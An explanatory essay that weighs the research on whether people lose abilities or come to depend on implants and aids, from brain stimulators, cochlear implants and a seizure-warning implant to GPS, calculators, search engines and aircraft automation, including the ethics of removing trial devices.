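But the fifteen people who managed on drugs may have had less to lose. When doctors switched off stimulation before the final decision, their motor scores worsened by 7.6 points, compared with 10.9 in the other group, though that difference could be due to chance. These fifteen people also did not recover the movement they had before surgery. Antenucci and colleagues suggest that stopping is fairly safe in the first three to five years, becomes riskier between five and ten, and then becomes easier for some patients as their main problems become ones that stimulation does not treat. They could not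 test the first part of this pattern with their own data, because everyone in the study had late-stage disease and most had used stimulation for many years.

The missing comparison is between long-term users with stimulation off and similar people who never had an implant. In *Subthalamic deep brain stimulation versus best medical treatment*, Maertens de Noordhout, Mouchamps and colleagues (2022) studied nearly the right groups, following 15 people with stimulators and 14 similar people on drugs alone for twelve years. The stimulator group had better motor scores at the end, but they were tested with stimulation on. The patients had also chosen their own treatment, so the groups may have differed in ways that the matching did not account for.

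For now, worsening disease explains much of the long-term decline, and dependence on the device could plausibly explain some of the sudden crises. Whatever the cause, a patient at risk of such a crisis needs a working device, even if losing it would cause no distress.

### Dystonia and lasting benefit

Stimulation can also leave lasting improvement. Dystonia causes involuntary muscle contractions that twist the body or hold it in abnormal positions. Surgeons treat severe cases by stimulating the internal globus pallidus, another deep brain structure involved in movement. The benefit often takes weeks or months to develop, which suggests that the pulses do more than block symptoms from moment to moment.

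Park, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Long-Term Clinical Outcome of Internal Globus Pallidus Deep Brain Stimulation for Dystonia*, followed 36 patients in Seoul. Five kept their benefit after stimulation ended, which happened a median of 76 months after implantation. They were then followed for a median of 18 months and a maximum of 43. One had stopped the device himself. Doctors stopped it for the other four because they had been well for a long time, after first pretending to switch it off to check for a psychological effect.

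If stimulation caused this improvement, it worked like the foot-drop stimulators that left people walking better with the device off. Park and colleagues discuss whether years of stimulation reorganised the brain's movement circuits enough for patients to stop needing it. That seems more plausible in many forms of dystonia than in Parkinson's disease, which keeps killing the cells that the circuits need. But one of the five patients had a progressive disorder in which iron builds up in the brain, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

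The case for lasting benefit would be stronger if the paper gave the patients' movement scores after stimulation ended, or the number who tried to stop and relapsed. Doctors also chose to switch off the device in people who were already doing unusually well, some of whom might have improved without it.

Other patients, such as those with cervical dystonia, which affects the neck, relapse quickly. *Reappearance of Symptoms after GPi-DBS Discontinuation in Cervical Dystonia* reports that some symptoms returned immediately and reached their preoperative level within two days. Symptoms returned more slowly in younger patients, and almost everyone tolerated the interruption well. In an earlier study of the same condition, symptoms returned within ten minutes and then stayed steady for five hours, but the researchers stopped measuring too early to see them worsen again.

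Relapse is occasionally severe. Park's team cites one patient with dystonia who had an acute rebound after stimulation suddenly stopped, and several others whose symptoms returned within a week and disappeared when doctors switched the device back on. A patient who has been well for years may be able to try stopping stimulation under supervision, but the Seoul series does not show how likely they are to succeed.

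### Hearing after a cochlear implant

The lasting hearing loss from cochlear implants comes largely from the operation and the body's reaction to it. The implant turns sound from a microphone into electrical pulses and sends them to the hearing nerve through a thin strip of electrodes inside the cochlea, the spiral-shaped hearing organ in the inner ear. Many recipients still hear some low-pitched sounds before surgery. This residual hearing can help them enjoy music and follow speech in noisy places, even after they get the implant.

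Audiologists measure a person's hearing threshold, the level in decibels of the quietest tone they can detect. Each increase of 10 decibels means ten times as much sound power. In *Cochlear Implant Electrode Impedance as Potential Biomarker for Residual Hearing*, Wimmer, Sclabas and colleagues (2022) studied 42 implant recipients in Switzerland. Their unaided thresholds had worsened by an average of 13.6 decibels three months after surgery and 19.5 decibels after six. At six months, a tone needed about 90 times as much power as before surgery for them to detect it.

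Even that average hides some complete losses. One patient's hearing fell by only 10 decibels, but that was all the measurable hearing they had. Studies that count how many people keep useful hearing avoid this problem, though their cutoffs differ. *Longitudinal study of hearing preservation and electrocochleography after cochlear implantation in adults* (Schleich, Galvin and colleagues, 2025) used 90 decibels for a fairly low tone. *Low-Frequency Hearing Preservation With Long Electrode Arrays* (Dillon, Buss and colleagues, 2019) used 80 decibels for a much lower tone.

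| Study | Measure of preserved hearing | Time after surgery or activation | People who met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schleich and colleagues | threshold of 90 decibels or better at 500 hertz | 12 months | 4 of 17 |
| Wimmer and colleagues | full or partial preservation on a standard scale | 6 months | 20 of 42 |
| Dillon and colleagues | threshold of 80 decibels or better at 125 hertz | 12 months | 6 of 25 |

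In Schleich's paper, 13 of 17 patients lost all their residual hearing within a year, crossing the 90-decibel limit. The paper's highlights give the rate of loss as 23.5%, but the results show that this was the share who kept their hearing, 4 of 17. Such a high rate of loss is not typical of all recipients. In an earlier review of 253 people, cited in the paper, 13% lost their residual hearing completely and another 24% lost more than 20 decibels. Schleich's patients had poorer hearing to begin with, so a smaller loss could take them past the limit, and many earlier studies followed people for only one to three months.

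The timing of the loss suggests that surgery and healing cause most of it. In Schleich's group, the average threshold rose from 74 to 101 decibels in the first month and then only to 107 by the end of the year. Most losses in the Swiss group also happened during surgery or in the following six months. Inserting the electrodes can injure tissue in the cochlea. The immune system may then react to the electrodes as a foreign body, causing inflammation, scarring and sometimes new bone growth there.

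Using the implant appears to matter less. Dillon and colleagues cite research that found no link between electrical stimulation and worsening hearing thresholds, but Schleich and colleagues list damage from overstimulation among the possible causes of later loss. Some recipients would have lost hearing even without surgery, because whatever first damaged their ears may still be damaging them. The other ear can sometimes serve as a comparison, if its hearing was similar at the start.

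Switching off or removing the implant does not repair this damage. In people, the cells that detect sound do not grow back once they die. Practice can restore many faded skills, but not hearing that depends on missing cells. Removal also requires another operation on the same ear, and scar tissue and new bone can remain after a surgeon takes the electrodes out.

A poor result soon after surgery is not always permanent, however. Three people in Dillon's study had thresholds above the 80-decibel limit when their implants were first activated but within it one to three months later. They may have had a temporary problem with sound reaching the inner ear. Dillon's clinic now retests recipients during the first year, since those who recover enough low-pitched hearing may benefit from a device that amplifies low sounds like a hearing aid and delivers higher ones electrically.

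Short electrode arrays are more likely than long ones to preserve low-pitched hearing, because the part of the cochlea that detects low pitches lies deepest. But if that hearing is lost anyway, people with short arrays usually understand speech less well than people with longer ones. A long array does not always destroy low-pitched hearing. In Dillon's study, which used a 31.5-millimetre array, eight of the 25 recipients still had usable low-pitched hearing in at least one test after surgery. Newer long arrays are also thinner and more flexible.

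Surgeons can also try to limit the injury. Robotic systems insert the electrodes more steadily and with less force than a human hand. Some arrays release dexamethasone, a drug that reduces inflammation, and others have coatings that reduce friction. Surgeons can monitor the cochlea's electrical response to sound during the operation, although it is still unclear how best to adjust the insertion when that response changes. For a patient with useful residual hearing, these precautions matter more than the option of removing the device later.

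### Spinal stimulation with training

Some implants help people practise the ability they assist. After a spinal cord injury, a few nerve fibres between the brain and the legs often survive, but their signals are too weak to produce movement. Electrodes placed over the lower spinal cord can make the circuits there more responsive to those signals.

In 2018, Fabien Wagner and colleagues described in *Nature* three people whose spinal cord injuries were more than four years old. The researchers timed electrical pulses from a spinal implant to match the leg movements each person was trying to make, and combined this stimulation with months of intensive walking practice. By the end, participants could voluntarily move some previously paralysed muscles with the stimulation off, though they still walked better with it on.

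In 2023, Henri Lorach and colleagues reported a similar result in a man with implants that linked his brain to his spinal cord. After training with the system, he could walk on crutches when it was off. These studies don't show how much of the improvement came from stimulation and how much from training. Spontaneous recovery is unlikely so long after an injury, but separating the effects of stimulation and training would require a comparison group that trained just as hard without stimulation.

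### An extra thumb for healthy people

All the implants so far compensate for a disease or an injury. Researchers have also given healthy people an extra body part to control, though it is worn, not implanted. In *Robotic hand augmentation drives changes in neural hand representation* (2021), Kieliba, Clode and colleagues spent five days training 20 people to use a robotic thumb. The device sits on the side of the right hand opposite the natural thumb, and the wearer moves it by pressing down with their big toes. Another 11 people wore a version that did not move.

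The participants wore the working thumb for about three hours a day and soon learned to pick up several objects with one hand. They could control it blindfolded or while doing arithmetic. But people with the motionless thumb, using their own five fingers, still did better on most training tasks. The exceptions were tasks in which the robotic thumb held something and left the natural fingers free.

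Before and after the training, the researchers scanned participants' brains while they moved one natural finger at a time. In the area that controls the right hand, the patterns of activity for different fingers had become more alike, while the left hand's patterns had not changed. Nobody wore the thumb in the scanner, so the change had outlasted its use. When some participants returned for another scan about a week later, the change had subsided, much as altered brain connections did after the arm-cast experiment.

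The scans do not show that anyone's natural hand became less skilful. In the researchers' computer simulation, either helpful or harmful adaptation could produce the same brain pattern. Participants coordinated their fingers differently while using the thumb, as they had been learning to do. The researchers also tested whether pressing with one finger made the others press involuntarily, and found no clear change.

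Other studies of healthy people have been brief. In *Emerging of new bioartificial corticospinal motor synergies using a robotic additional thumb*, a few minutes of training changed the signals from brain to hand when people imagined grasping objects. *Functional Reorganization After Four-Week Brain–Computer Interface-Controlled Supernumerary Robotic Finger Training* was a pilot study that tracked brain activity over four weeks of training with an extra finger. In *Augmentation-related brain plasticity*, Di Pino, Maravita and colleagues (2014) noted that few studies had examined how augmentation affects the brain, and drew on research on prostheses and ordinary tools.

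These experiments are too short to predict what would happen to someone who used an extra thumb at work for ten years and then had to stop. Five days of use left a trace that faded in about a week, but years of use might have a larger or more lasting effect. To find out, researchers would need to test how well long-term wearers do everyday tasks with their natural hands after taking the thumb off, and compare their results with those of people in similar jobs who never wore one.

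## Why can a device be hard to give up even when it can be removed?

People can find a device hard to give up even if removing it does them no physical harm. They may depend on it psychologically, because they feel safe or confident only when they have it, or practically, because they have arranged their work, travel or medication around it. Both kinds of dependence can occur without the bodily withdrawal that some people suffer when deep brain stimulation stops. They can also occur in people who have lost no skill, such as someone who declines to work without an AI model but could still do the job.

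### An implant that predicted seizures

Many people with epilepsy cannot tell when their next seizure will come. In an Australian trial, surgeons implanted a warning device made by the Seattle company NeuroVista in 15 people whose seizures did not respond to drugs. Sixteen electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity, and a unit under the collarbone sent the recordings to a handheld receiver. Software identified the patterns that came before each person's seizures, and the receiver then warned the person with a light and a beep. The implant did not stimulate the brain, so users had to act on the warning themselves, by taking medication or finding somewhere safe.

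Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, report interviews with six of the 15. Four said the device had given them more confidence or control. A fifth ignored its warnings. The sixth, called Patient 3 in the paper, felt she had lost control of her life and became depressed.

Patient 6 was the most attached to the device. It had seemed alien at first, but she came to regard it as part of herself. She could bake and shower safely, and make decisions without worrying about what might happen. "With this device I found myself," she said. Most of the others described a change in what they felt able to do, not in who they were. *Narrative Devices*, a later analysis of the same interviews, notes that Gilbert's team found a changed sense of self in only two of the six patients, but argues that the team's view of identity was too narrow.

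Six interviews are too few to show how common these reactions are. Nobody tested whether the users' new confidence matched what they could do. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that Patient 6, who felt that nothing could stop her, may have had a distorted view of her own abilities.

### Grief and relief after removal

The 2017 paper does not describe what removal meant to these people. Christine Kenneally's 2021 *New Yorker* article, *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, tells the stories of two participants, Rita Leggett and Hannah Galvin. Leggett is almost certainly Patient 6, and Galvin's account closely matches Patient 3's, so they should not count as additional cases.

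Leggett had lived happily with the implant for about three years when NeuroVista ran out of money in 2013. Her doctors let her keep it as long as they could, but the company would no longer be able to help if the battery failed, a wire broke or the site became infected. Her husband looked into a second mortgage to pay for keeping it. After surgeons took it out, she felt she had left part of herself behind, and nobody offered her counselling. Six years later she still wept when she talked about it.

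Yet by then Leggett was managing her epilepsy better than she had before the implant. Her frequent seizures used to leave her confused for a long time, which made it hard to notice signs that another was coming. After losing the device, she learned to recognise a "flip-floppy" feeling and take medication, sometimes after asking her husband's opinion. She told Kenneally that she no longer had seizures. The device may have helped her learn to do without it, as some foot-drop stimulators help people walk unaided. But this is one person's account, and her epilepsy or its treatment may have changed for other reasons.

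Galvin hated the device almost from the start. She had coped with epilepsy by thinking about it as little as possible, but the receiver kept flashing warnings at her. The warnings were accurate, and on some days she had up to a hundred very small seizures, far more than she or her doctors had realised. She was still enormously relieved when surgeons removed the implant, so a device's accuracy does not determine whether someone will want to keep it.

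People can also see an implant as part of themselves without being troubled by it. In *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, one man cheerfully described himself as a cyborg and was surprised when his doctor insisted that he was a person. Other participants felt more like the people they had been before the disease.

### What researchers record about removal

*Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 publications on the removal of neural devices. About two-thirds were about deep brain stimulation, and only seven were about brain–computer interfaces, which include NeuroVista's implant.

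Medical complications, most commonly infection, were a reason for removal in 83 of the publications. Hardware faults were a reason in 44, lack of benefit in 26, and changes in thinking or behaviour in six. These figures count publications, not patients, and one publication could give several reasons, so they do not show what share of removals each problem caused. In 44 publications, "explantation" did not always mean permanent removal. Some used the word for replacing a battery or repairing part of the system.

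None of the studies systematically assessed people's psychological state before and after removal, and few recorded what users thought. Surgeons can therefore use the research to estimate the risk of infection, but not how many people will react to removal as Leggett did and how many as Galvin did.

Medical benefit does not reliably predict whether someone will want to keep a device. Five studies reported that people had spinal stimulators removed because their pain had gone. The review also describes a woman whose brain stimulator did nothing for her obsessive-compulsive disorder but made her noticeably happier, and who asked her doctors to leave it on.

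### Does earlier consent settle the matter?

People who join a trial may agree before surgery that doctors will remove the device when the study ends. *Consent in flux* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) argues that this agreement may not be enough to justify removing a brain–computer interface years later. In March 2026, China approved one such interface for routine clinical use, an implant that helps paralysed people move their hands.

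Their argument holds even if the original consent was sound. A person can understand the surgical risks and still be unable to know what living with the device will be like. If they come to rely on it and feel that it is part of how they act, removing it takes away something they did not have when they consented, and may harm them in a way they could not have foreseen.

Illness, childbirth and many other experiences also change people, and Zhao and Lin do not think that change alone cancels an earlier agreement. They add a claim from the philosophy of mind, that a device someone constantly relies on and trusts can become part of their thinking or agency. In their view, this combination of ignorance beforehand and integration afterwards calls for a new decision. They propose five steps:

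1. Find out whether the person depends on the device or experiences it as part of themselves. If not, the usual plan for removal applies, with routine consent.
2. Compare the medical risks of keeping the device with the physical and psychological harm of removing it. A serious risk that doctors cannot manage may make removal necessary.
3. Establish what the person wants now, and whether they are able to decide freely. Someone who is undecided should get time and counselling, while someone who lacks the capacity to decide needs a representative.
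4. Check whether anyone can supply batteries, software updates and medical monitoring, and who will be responsible for them.
5. If the person wants to keep the device, and doing so is safe and practical, let them keep it and review the decision regularly. Otherwise remove it, with psychological support before and afterwards.

Researchers would also discuss consent again at set points, such as when the person has learned to control the device and when the trial is about to end. Leaving the study would not automatically mean having the device removed.

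Part of this conclusion does not depend on any theory about where the mind ends. Removal is an operation, and doctors ordinarily need a competent adult's consent at the time they operate. A form signed years earlier should not override a refusal today. Zhao and Lin make a similar point about advance directives, the instructions people leave for their future medical care, which generally do not bind someone who is still competent and has changed their mind.

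Zhao and Lin also propose that keeping an integrated device should be the default, and the philosophical claim matters more for this proposal. The evidence for it is thin. Their main example of harm from removal, "Patient R", is Leggett under another name. Cassinadri and Ienca (2024), in *Non-voluntary BCI explantation*, analyse the same case, so researchers have studied fewer people with this harm than the number of papers suggests.

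The first step would also be hard to carry out. Zhao and Lin suggest using questionnaires about satisfaction with assistive devices, but a person can be very satisfied with a device they could easily do without. They also treat blaming oneself for a device's errors as a sign of integration, although people blame themselves for the errors of ordinary keyboards too.

### Trials must be able to end

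A trial may have to stop because the device is unsafe, does not work or costs too much. Vooijs and colleagues describe the worry that a duty to provide lifelong care, upgrades and access could prevent researchers from running such trials. Future patients would then lose treatments that the trials might have produced.

American courts have accepted a version of this argument. *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Post-Trial Access* (Foulkes, Versalovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2006 case in which trial participants asked a court to make the drug company Amgen keep supplying an experimental Parkinson's treatment. The court refused, partly because Amgen had not signed the consent agreement and had made no clear promise of its own. The judges also worried about discouraging companies from sponsoring trials. This case and the similar ones in the article concerned experimental drugs.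 Foulkes and colleagues think brain implants should be considered separately because they are invasive, they are meant to stay in the body for life, and people can come to depend on them.

Zhao and Lin can answer part of the objection, because researchers can end a study without surgery by stopping data collection and leaving the implant in place. According to Foulkes and colleagues, most participants in neural implant trials already keep their device after it has been switched off. This does little for someone who wants the device to work.

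The objection would be stronger if Zhao and Lin proposed an unlimited duty to pay for upkeep, but their fourth step makes keeping the device depend on finding someone to support it. Leggett relied on her implant, identified with it and wanted to keep it, but with NeuroVista gone, her case would probably have failed at that step. The framework would have given her counselling and a fuller discussion, but she might still have lost the device.

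A trial's sponsor could do more for someone in her position by promising support for a fixed period, and setting aside money for it, before the first operation. The trial could then end on schedule, and what happened to the participants would not depend on whether the company survived. This would make research more expensive and might rule out some small trials, but the added cost would be limited and sponsors could know it in advance.

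In *Definition of Implanted Neurological Device Abandonment*, Okun, Marjenin and colleagues (2024) also try to protect participants without treating every failed trial as a wrong. The 11 experts, two of whom have implants, say that stopping a trial is not abandonment if researchers warned participants that it might happen, told them when it did and helped them find other treatment. They do count it as abandonment if the consent process failed to cover continued access and the organisers then made no reasonable effort to help participants who were benefiting.

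### When the maker stops supporting a device

Approval for sale does not guarantee support either. Second Sight, a California company, sold a retinal implant called the Argus II to people who had lost their sight to an inherited eye disease. A camera on a pair of glasses captured the scene, and electrodes on the retina turned it into patterns of light that the user learned to interpret. In 2022 Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that more than 350 people had received the company's implants. Second Sight had stopped making them in 2019 and nearly went out of business the following year, leaving users without dependable repairs or spare parts. A fault in the glasses could end a user's artificial vision even if the implant and the eye were unchanged.

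Leggett lost a working implant because nobody would be there to maintain it, and Argus II users kept theirs without reliable maintenance. In both cases, users lost much of their control over whether and when to stop because of a company's finances. Pugh's stronger sense of "reversible" requires that control.

Okun and colleagues count it as abandonment when a patient is not given reasonable support before the end of a device's labelled lifetime, or when urgent problems such as infection are not dealt with. Their definition covers devices on sale as well as those in trials. But a bankrupt company may be unable to meet these duties, and somebody else then has to pay. Foulkes and colleagues report that insurers often refuse to pay for maintaining experimental implants, replacing their batteries or even removing them.

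People can worry about losing a device's help while it is still working. Neurotech Reports, a trade newsletter, describes a talk by a woman named Ellis, who calls herself completely dependent on her brain stimulator and fears that she may one day be unable to get a new battery. Foulkes and colleagues quote a former trial participant, who may be the same person, as saying that the stimulator treats depression but doesn't cure it, and that the illness would return if the device turned off.

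How easily someone can give up a device therefore depends on their alternatives as well as their body. Giving it up may become easier if a good drug appears, and can become unsafe if the only alternative disappears. A blind person who has kept up their skill with a cane can still use it when a retinal implant fails, but someone who turned to a brain stimulator because every other treatment had failed may have no alternative.

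In *Patient-centered empirical research on ethically relevant psychosocial and cultural aspects*, Schulz, Harzheim and colleagues (2023) reviewed 69 studies of people with hearing, eye and heart implants and found little or no evidence on sustainability, which includes long-term costs and upkeep. Before surgery, patients need to know who will replace the battery, who will pay for it and what they could use instead if the manufacturer closed.

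## Do calculators, search engines and satellite navigation weaken the abilities they replace?

Despite many warnings, researchers have yet to show convincingly that calculators, search engines or satellite navigation weaken people's skills, though little of the evidence covers long use. People have used all three for decades and can give them up without surgery, so they are useful cases for studying whether abilities weaken slowly. Pupils who learn mathematics with calculators generally do at least as well when working without them as pupils who never used them. People remember less of what they expect to look up, and often learn less about places they reach by following directions, but mostly because they never learned those facts and routes in the first place.

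### Satellite navigation

A driver who follows spoken directions doesn't have to watch for landmarks or keep track of where they are. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) investigated whether people who often drive this way navigate worse without help. They tested 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove at least four days a week in Montreal, and used detailed interviews to estimate how many hours each person had spent using GPS over their lifetime.

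Participants explored two virtual mazes surrounded by mountains, trees and other landmarks. In one, they learned which path in each of six pairs led to an object. The researchers then rearranged the pairs without moving the objects. Someone who had learned where an object lay relative to the landmarks could still find it, but someone who had memorised a rule such as "left at the pyramids" would often choose wrongly. After exploring the other maze, participants drew a map of it.

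People with more hours of GPS use did slightly worse on the first round of rearranged pairs (a correlation of −0.22), drew poorer maps (also −0.22) and noticed fewer landmarks (−0.26), but they learned the mazes as quickly as people with fewer hours. These correlations account for only about 5% to 7% of the differences between people. The researchers used one-sided tests because they had predicted harm. In a sample of 50, a correlation must be at least about 0.28 in either direction to be statistically significant on the usual two-sided test, and none of the correlations with lifetime GPS use was that large.

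About three years later, 13 of the 50 returned. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime tended to decline more in map drawing (correlation −0.52) and on the second round of rearranged pairs (−0.68). With only 13 people, the second correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.91 to −0.10. The correlation for the first round was close to zero. The researchers calculated 22 correlations between GPS habits and changes in performance. Seven were statistically significant, but the researchers caution that some could be spurious.

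Poor navigators may also use GPS more because they need it. *Offloading items from memory* reports a comparable result from memory experiments. People with less short-term memory capacity, measured when they couldn't write anything down, wrote more down when they had the choice.

Dahmani and Bohbot think this explanation is unlikely for GPS, because heavy users did not rate their own sense of direction any lower. But those ratings were unrelated to performance in the map-drawing maze, and people who rated themselves highly did somewhat worse on the rearranged pairs. Some people could therefore have relied on GPS because they navigated badly, without rating themselves low. *How is GPS used?* also reports that people who depend on GPS tend to be more anxious about finding their way and less inclined to explore. Either trait could make them worse navigators with or without GPS.

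In a much larger study, *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation* (Yavuz, He and colleagues, 2024), 817 American adults played a mobile game in which they studied a map, closed it and steered a boat to a series of targets. People who relied more on GPS did not take longer routes, and the margin of error allowed for only a very small harmful association. Participants reported their GPS use over the past month, so the study could have missed an effect that builds up over many years. But the result is hard to reconcile with a large loss of ability among ordinary users.

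*GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* similarly found that healthy older people who used GPS more rated their sense of direction lower but did no worse on objective tests. The researchers suggest that these drivers had developed their skills before GPS became common. If so, the result is weaker evidence that GPS is harmless for people who have never had to find their own way.

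In *GPS use and navigation ability*, Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024) reviewed 23 studies and pooled the results of 18. GPS use was associated with poorer knowledge of the surroundings (−0.18) and a lower self-rated sense of direction (−0.25), but had no clear relationship with wayfinding, meaning how well people choose and follow a route. They judged 16 of the 23 studies to have a moderate or high risk of bias, and they think cause and effect may run both ways.

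We can learn little about unaided ability from the wayfinding result, because eight of the nine experiments measured people while they were using GPS. The ninth tested its participants before and after three months with GPS glasses and found no significant change. A before-and-after comparison is the right kind, but participants wore the glasses for only about three hours a week, and the study had a high risk of bias.

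Six experiments on knowledge of the surroundings mostly tested whether people had learned the place they had just travelled through. Two found that GPS users had learned less, two found no difference, and two found that GPS users did better on some measures, though in one of these, participants could still use GPS during the test. A person who arrives without knowing the route never learned it, which is different from losing a skill, and they could probably learn it by making the trip unaided.

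Dahmani and Bohbot's results could also reflect a changed habit rather than a faded skill. Several of their measures depended on which strategy people chose or how many landmarks they noticed, and heavy GPS users might do better if told to look around. The researchers did not test this or give heavy users any practice, so they cannot rule out either explanation. Most drivers also have less navigational skill to lose than the London taxi drivers who spent years memorising the city.

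### Calculators

Research on calculators has an advantage over most research on GPS because it can compare classes taught with and without the aid, then test both groups unaided. Aimee Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis of 54 such studies of school pupils found that both calculation and problem-solving improved when calculators were part of teaching and testing. Results from tests taken without a calculator matter more here, and *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes*, Ellington's 2000 doctoral dissertation, reports them separately for 53 studies.

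Ellington found no group of pupils whose unaided skills had suffered from using calculators in lessons. On tests taken without calculators, pupils in all grades who had used them in lessons solved problems better than those who hadn't. Pencil-and-paper skills improved among low-ability pupils of every age and among average pupils in high school. Younger pupils of average ability, and high-ability pupils of any age, were neither better nor worse at calculation.

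An earlier synthesis of 79 studies, by Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart in 1986, found that calculator use improved basic skills in every grade except the fourth. American children in that grade are about nine or ten and still practising written arithmetic, so a failure to acquire the skill would be most likely to appear then. Ellington's later data did not show such harm, so the danger may depend on how teachers use calculators at that age.

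Later reviews have also been broadly favourable, including Ellington's 2006 review of graphing calculators and Tokpah's 2008 review of computer algebra systems, which can rearrange and solve whole equations. The size of the benefit varied with the pupils' grade and the type of test.

These studies are about learning, so they provide little evidence about adults who can already calculate and then stop. Ellington found too little data to draw conclusions about how well pupils retained their skills, or to analyse whether they could apply them to new kinds of problem. An accountant who hasn't done long division for twenty years may well have become slow at it. Research on skill decay would predict that, and the classroom studies do not contradict it.

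### Search engines

In 2011 Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published four experiments in *Science* on what they called "Google effects on memory". In one, people typed trivia statements into a computer. Those who believed the computer would save the statements recalled fewer of them than those who believed it would erase them. People who expected to have access to information were also better at remembering where to find it.

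A different experiment in the same paper has failed to replicate. People answered difficult general-knowledge questions and then named the colours of words on a screen. They were slower with computer-related words, which the researchers took as a sign that hard questions had made them think of computers. The Social Sciences Replication Project, which repeated experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, did not reproduce this result in 2018. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, could not confirm it either.

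Those failures do not directly test the claim that people remember less of what they expect to look up. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless excludes the 2011 paper as evidence entirely. That seems too strict for the recall finding, which has some independent support. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021) describes a later experiment in which people remembered word lists less accurately when they expected to have the lists available. The effect may, however, appear only when people trust the computer to keep the information.

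The meta-analysis *Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024) adds less evidence than its size suggests. It combined 35 comparisons from 22 articles and reported a moderate overall effect, but the outcomes ranged from brain activity to people's confidence in their own memory, and one of the articles compared reading exams taken on screen and on paper. In the category closest to direct tests of thinking and memory, the estimate was 0.56 standard deviations, with a margin of error that included zero. The clearest result for confidence was 0.91 standard deviations. People who search a lot may overrate what they know, which is not a loss of memory but would matter if they had to manage without a search engine.

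It is usually sensible not to memorise a fact that can be looked up in seconds. People who rely on looking it up will lack that fact when the connection fails, but this does not show that they have become worse at memorising. Searching can also become a habit. Gong and Yang cite an experiment in which even brief training in internet search increased people's impulse to search when they met another unfamiliar question.

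### An experiment on offloading

Grinschgl and colleagues measured both the benefit of offloading and its harm to memory. In their first experiment, 172 students copied layouts of 12 pictures on a tablet. They could not see the original and their copy at the same time, so they had to choose between memorising several pictures at a time and looking back often. Half had to wait two seconds whenever they wanted to see the original.

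Students who didn't have to wait looked at the original 3.6 times per layout, compared with 2.3 for those who did. They also worked faster, taking 49 seconds per layout instead of 55, excluding the waiting time. But in a later surprise test, they put 5.9 of the 12 pictures in the right places, compared with 7.1 for the students who had waited. The groups did not differ on two other memory tests taken between the copying and the surprise test. Students who offloaded more had therefore stored less of the material without becoming worse at memorising, at least within an hour.

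The third experiment involved another 172 students. The researchers made half of them copy one picture at a time, the most offloading the task allows, and told half of each group that a memory test would follow.

| How students copied | Told about the test? | Seconds per layout | Pictures placed correctly later, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own way | No | 42.6 | 4.7 |
| Their own way | Yes | 45.4 | 5.2 |
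| One at a time | No | 35.4 | 1.8 |
| One at a time | Yes | 45.4 | 4.2 |

When students knew about the test, they remembered more than twice as much after copying one picture at a time. They also lost their advantage in speed, because they took ten seconds longer over each layout, probably to memorise it. People can still learn while using an aid if they intend to learn and spend time on it, but they may then lose some of the time the aid saves.

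People may also keep offloading when it no longer helps. Florean, Stragà and colleagues (2026), in *Get the unbalance right*, describe an earlier experiment in which people planned routes on paper maps. Marking the map with a pen improved their plans only when the maps were difficult, but they used the pen on easy maps too, especially if they had done the difficult ones first. Florean and colleagues call worries about long-term harm from offloading "mainly speculative" for now, since most experiments last no more than a session or two.

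### From calculators to aids that do the whole task

The classroom studies do not fit Krakauer's claim that competitive tools such as calculators erode the skill they replace, at least for pupils who still have arithmetic lessons. These studies are the best reason to doubt that newer aids, such as AI models that write an entire essay or solve an entire problem, must weaken their users.

Calculators seem to help because they free pupils to work on other parts of a problem, and pupils did get better at problem-solving. A programmer who leaves routine code to an AI model might improve at design in the same way. Margondai and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Benge and Scullin, covering 57 studies and more than 400,000 older adults. It found that people who used more everyday technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. This is weaker support than the calculator studies, because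 people whose minds are already failing may stop using technology.

A pupil with a calculator still has to work out what to calculate and whether the answer makes sense. An AI model can do both of these too, leaving the user with nothing to practise. Margondai and colleagues make this argument but treat it as a hypothesis, since the early evidence for it is limited. Computer algebra systems are a possible counterexample, because they carry out long procedures and pupils still benefited from using them. But the pupils used them in lessons designed to teach mathematics, and somebody still had to turn the problem into equations.

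The setting may matter as much as the tool. Pupils who use calculators usually also practise on paper and expect to take some tests unaided. The copying experiment suggests that people learn more when they expect to work unaided later. Someone who uses an AI model at work may not practise without it or expect to have to work without it, and their employer may want the time it saves to go to other work.

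The evidence on calculators therefore applies best to aids that take over one step of a task, used by people who still plan the work and sometimes do all of it themselves. It is weak evidence about aids that do the whole task, especially for beginners. Satellite navigation is closer to that kind of aid because the driver only has to follow instructions. The evidence on it is less favourable than the evidence on calculators, but too weak to establish lasting harm. Experiments in which pupils practise mathematics with an AI chatbot and then lose access to it are a more direct test.

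## Can airline pilots still fly when the automation is gone?

Airline pilots can usually still steer an aircraft by hand when its automation is off, though those with little recent practice do it less precisely. They have more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the route and working out which instrument is wrong. Researchers can test both kinds of skill in a simulator by switching off one system at a time.

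### What each system takes over

A pilot without automation reads the instruments, decides how to move the controls, moves them and keeps track of where the aircraft is. Separate systems can now do each of these jobs. The flight director calculates which control movements would keep the aircraft on its planned path and displays them as bars on a screen for the pilot to follow. The autopilot makes the movements, and the autothrottle adjusts the engines.

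The flight management computer handles navigation. Before departure, the crew enters the route as a series of points with courses, altitudes and speeds. The computer calculates distances, times and fuel, tracks the aircraft's position and moves on to the next leg at each point. An alerting system monitors the instruments and warns the crew when one fails.

Pilots can fly by hand in two ways. With the autopilot off and the flight director on, they move the controls but don't have to work out which movements to make. With both off, which pilots call flying on raw data, they have to work out the movements as well.

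Automation also leaves pilots some mental work. Airlines expect them to check the computer's route against a chart and to back up its calculations with rough ones of their own. A pilot who does this conscientiously should lose less skill than one who has stopped flying.

### Testing pilots without their automation

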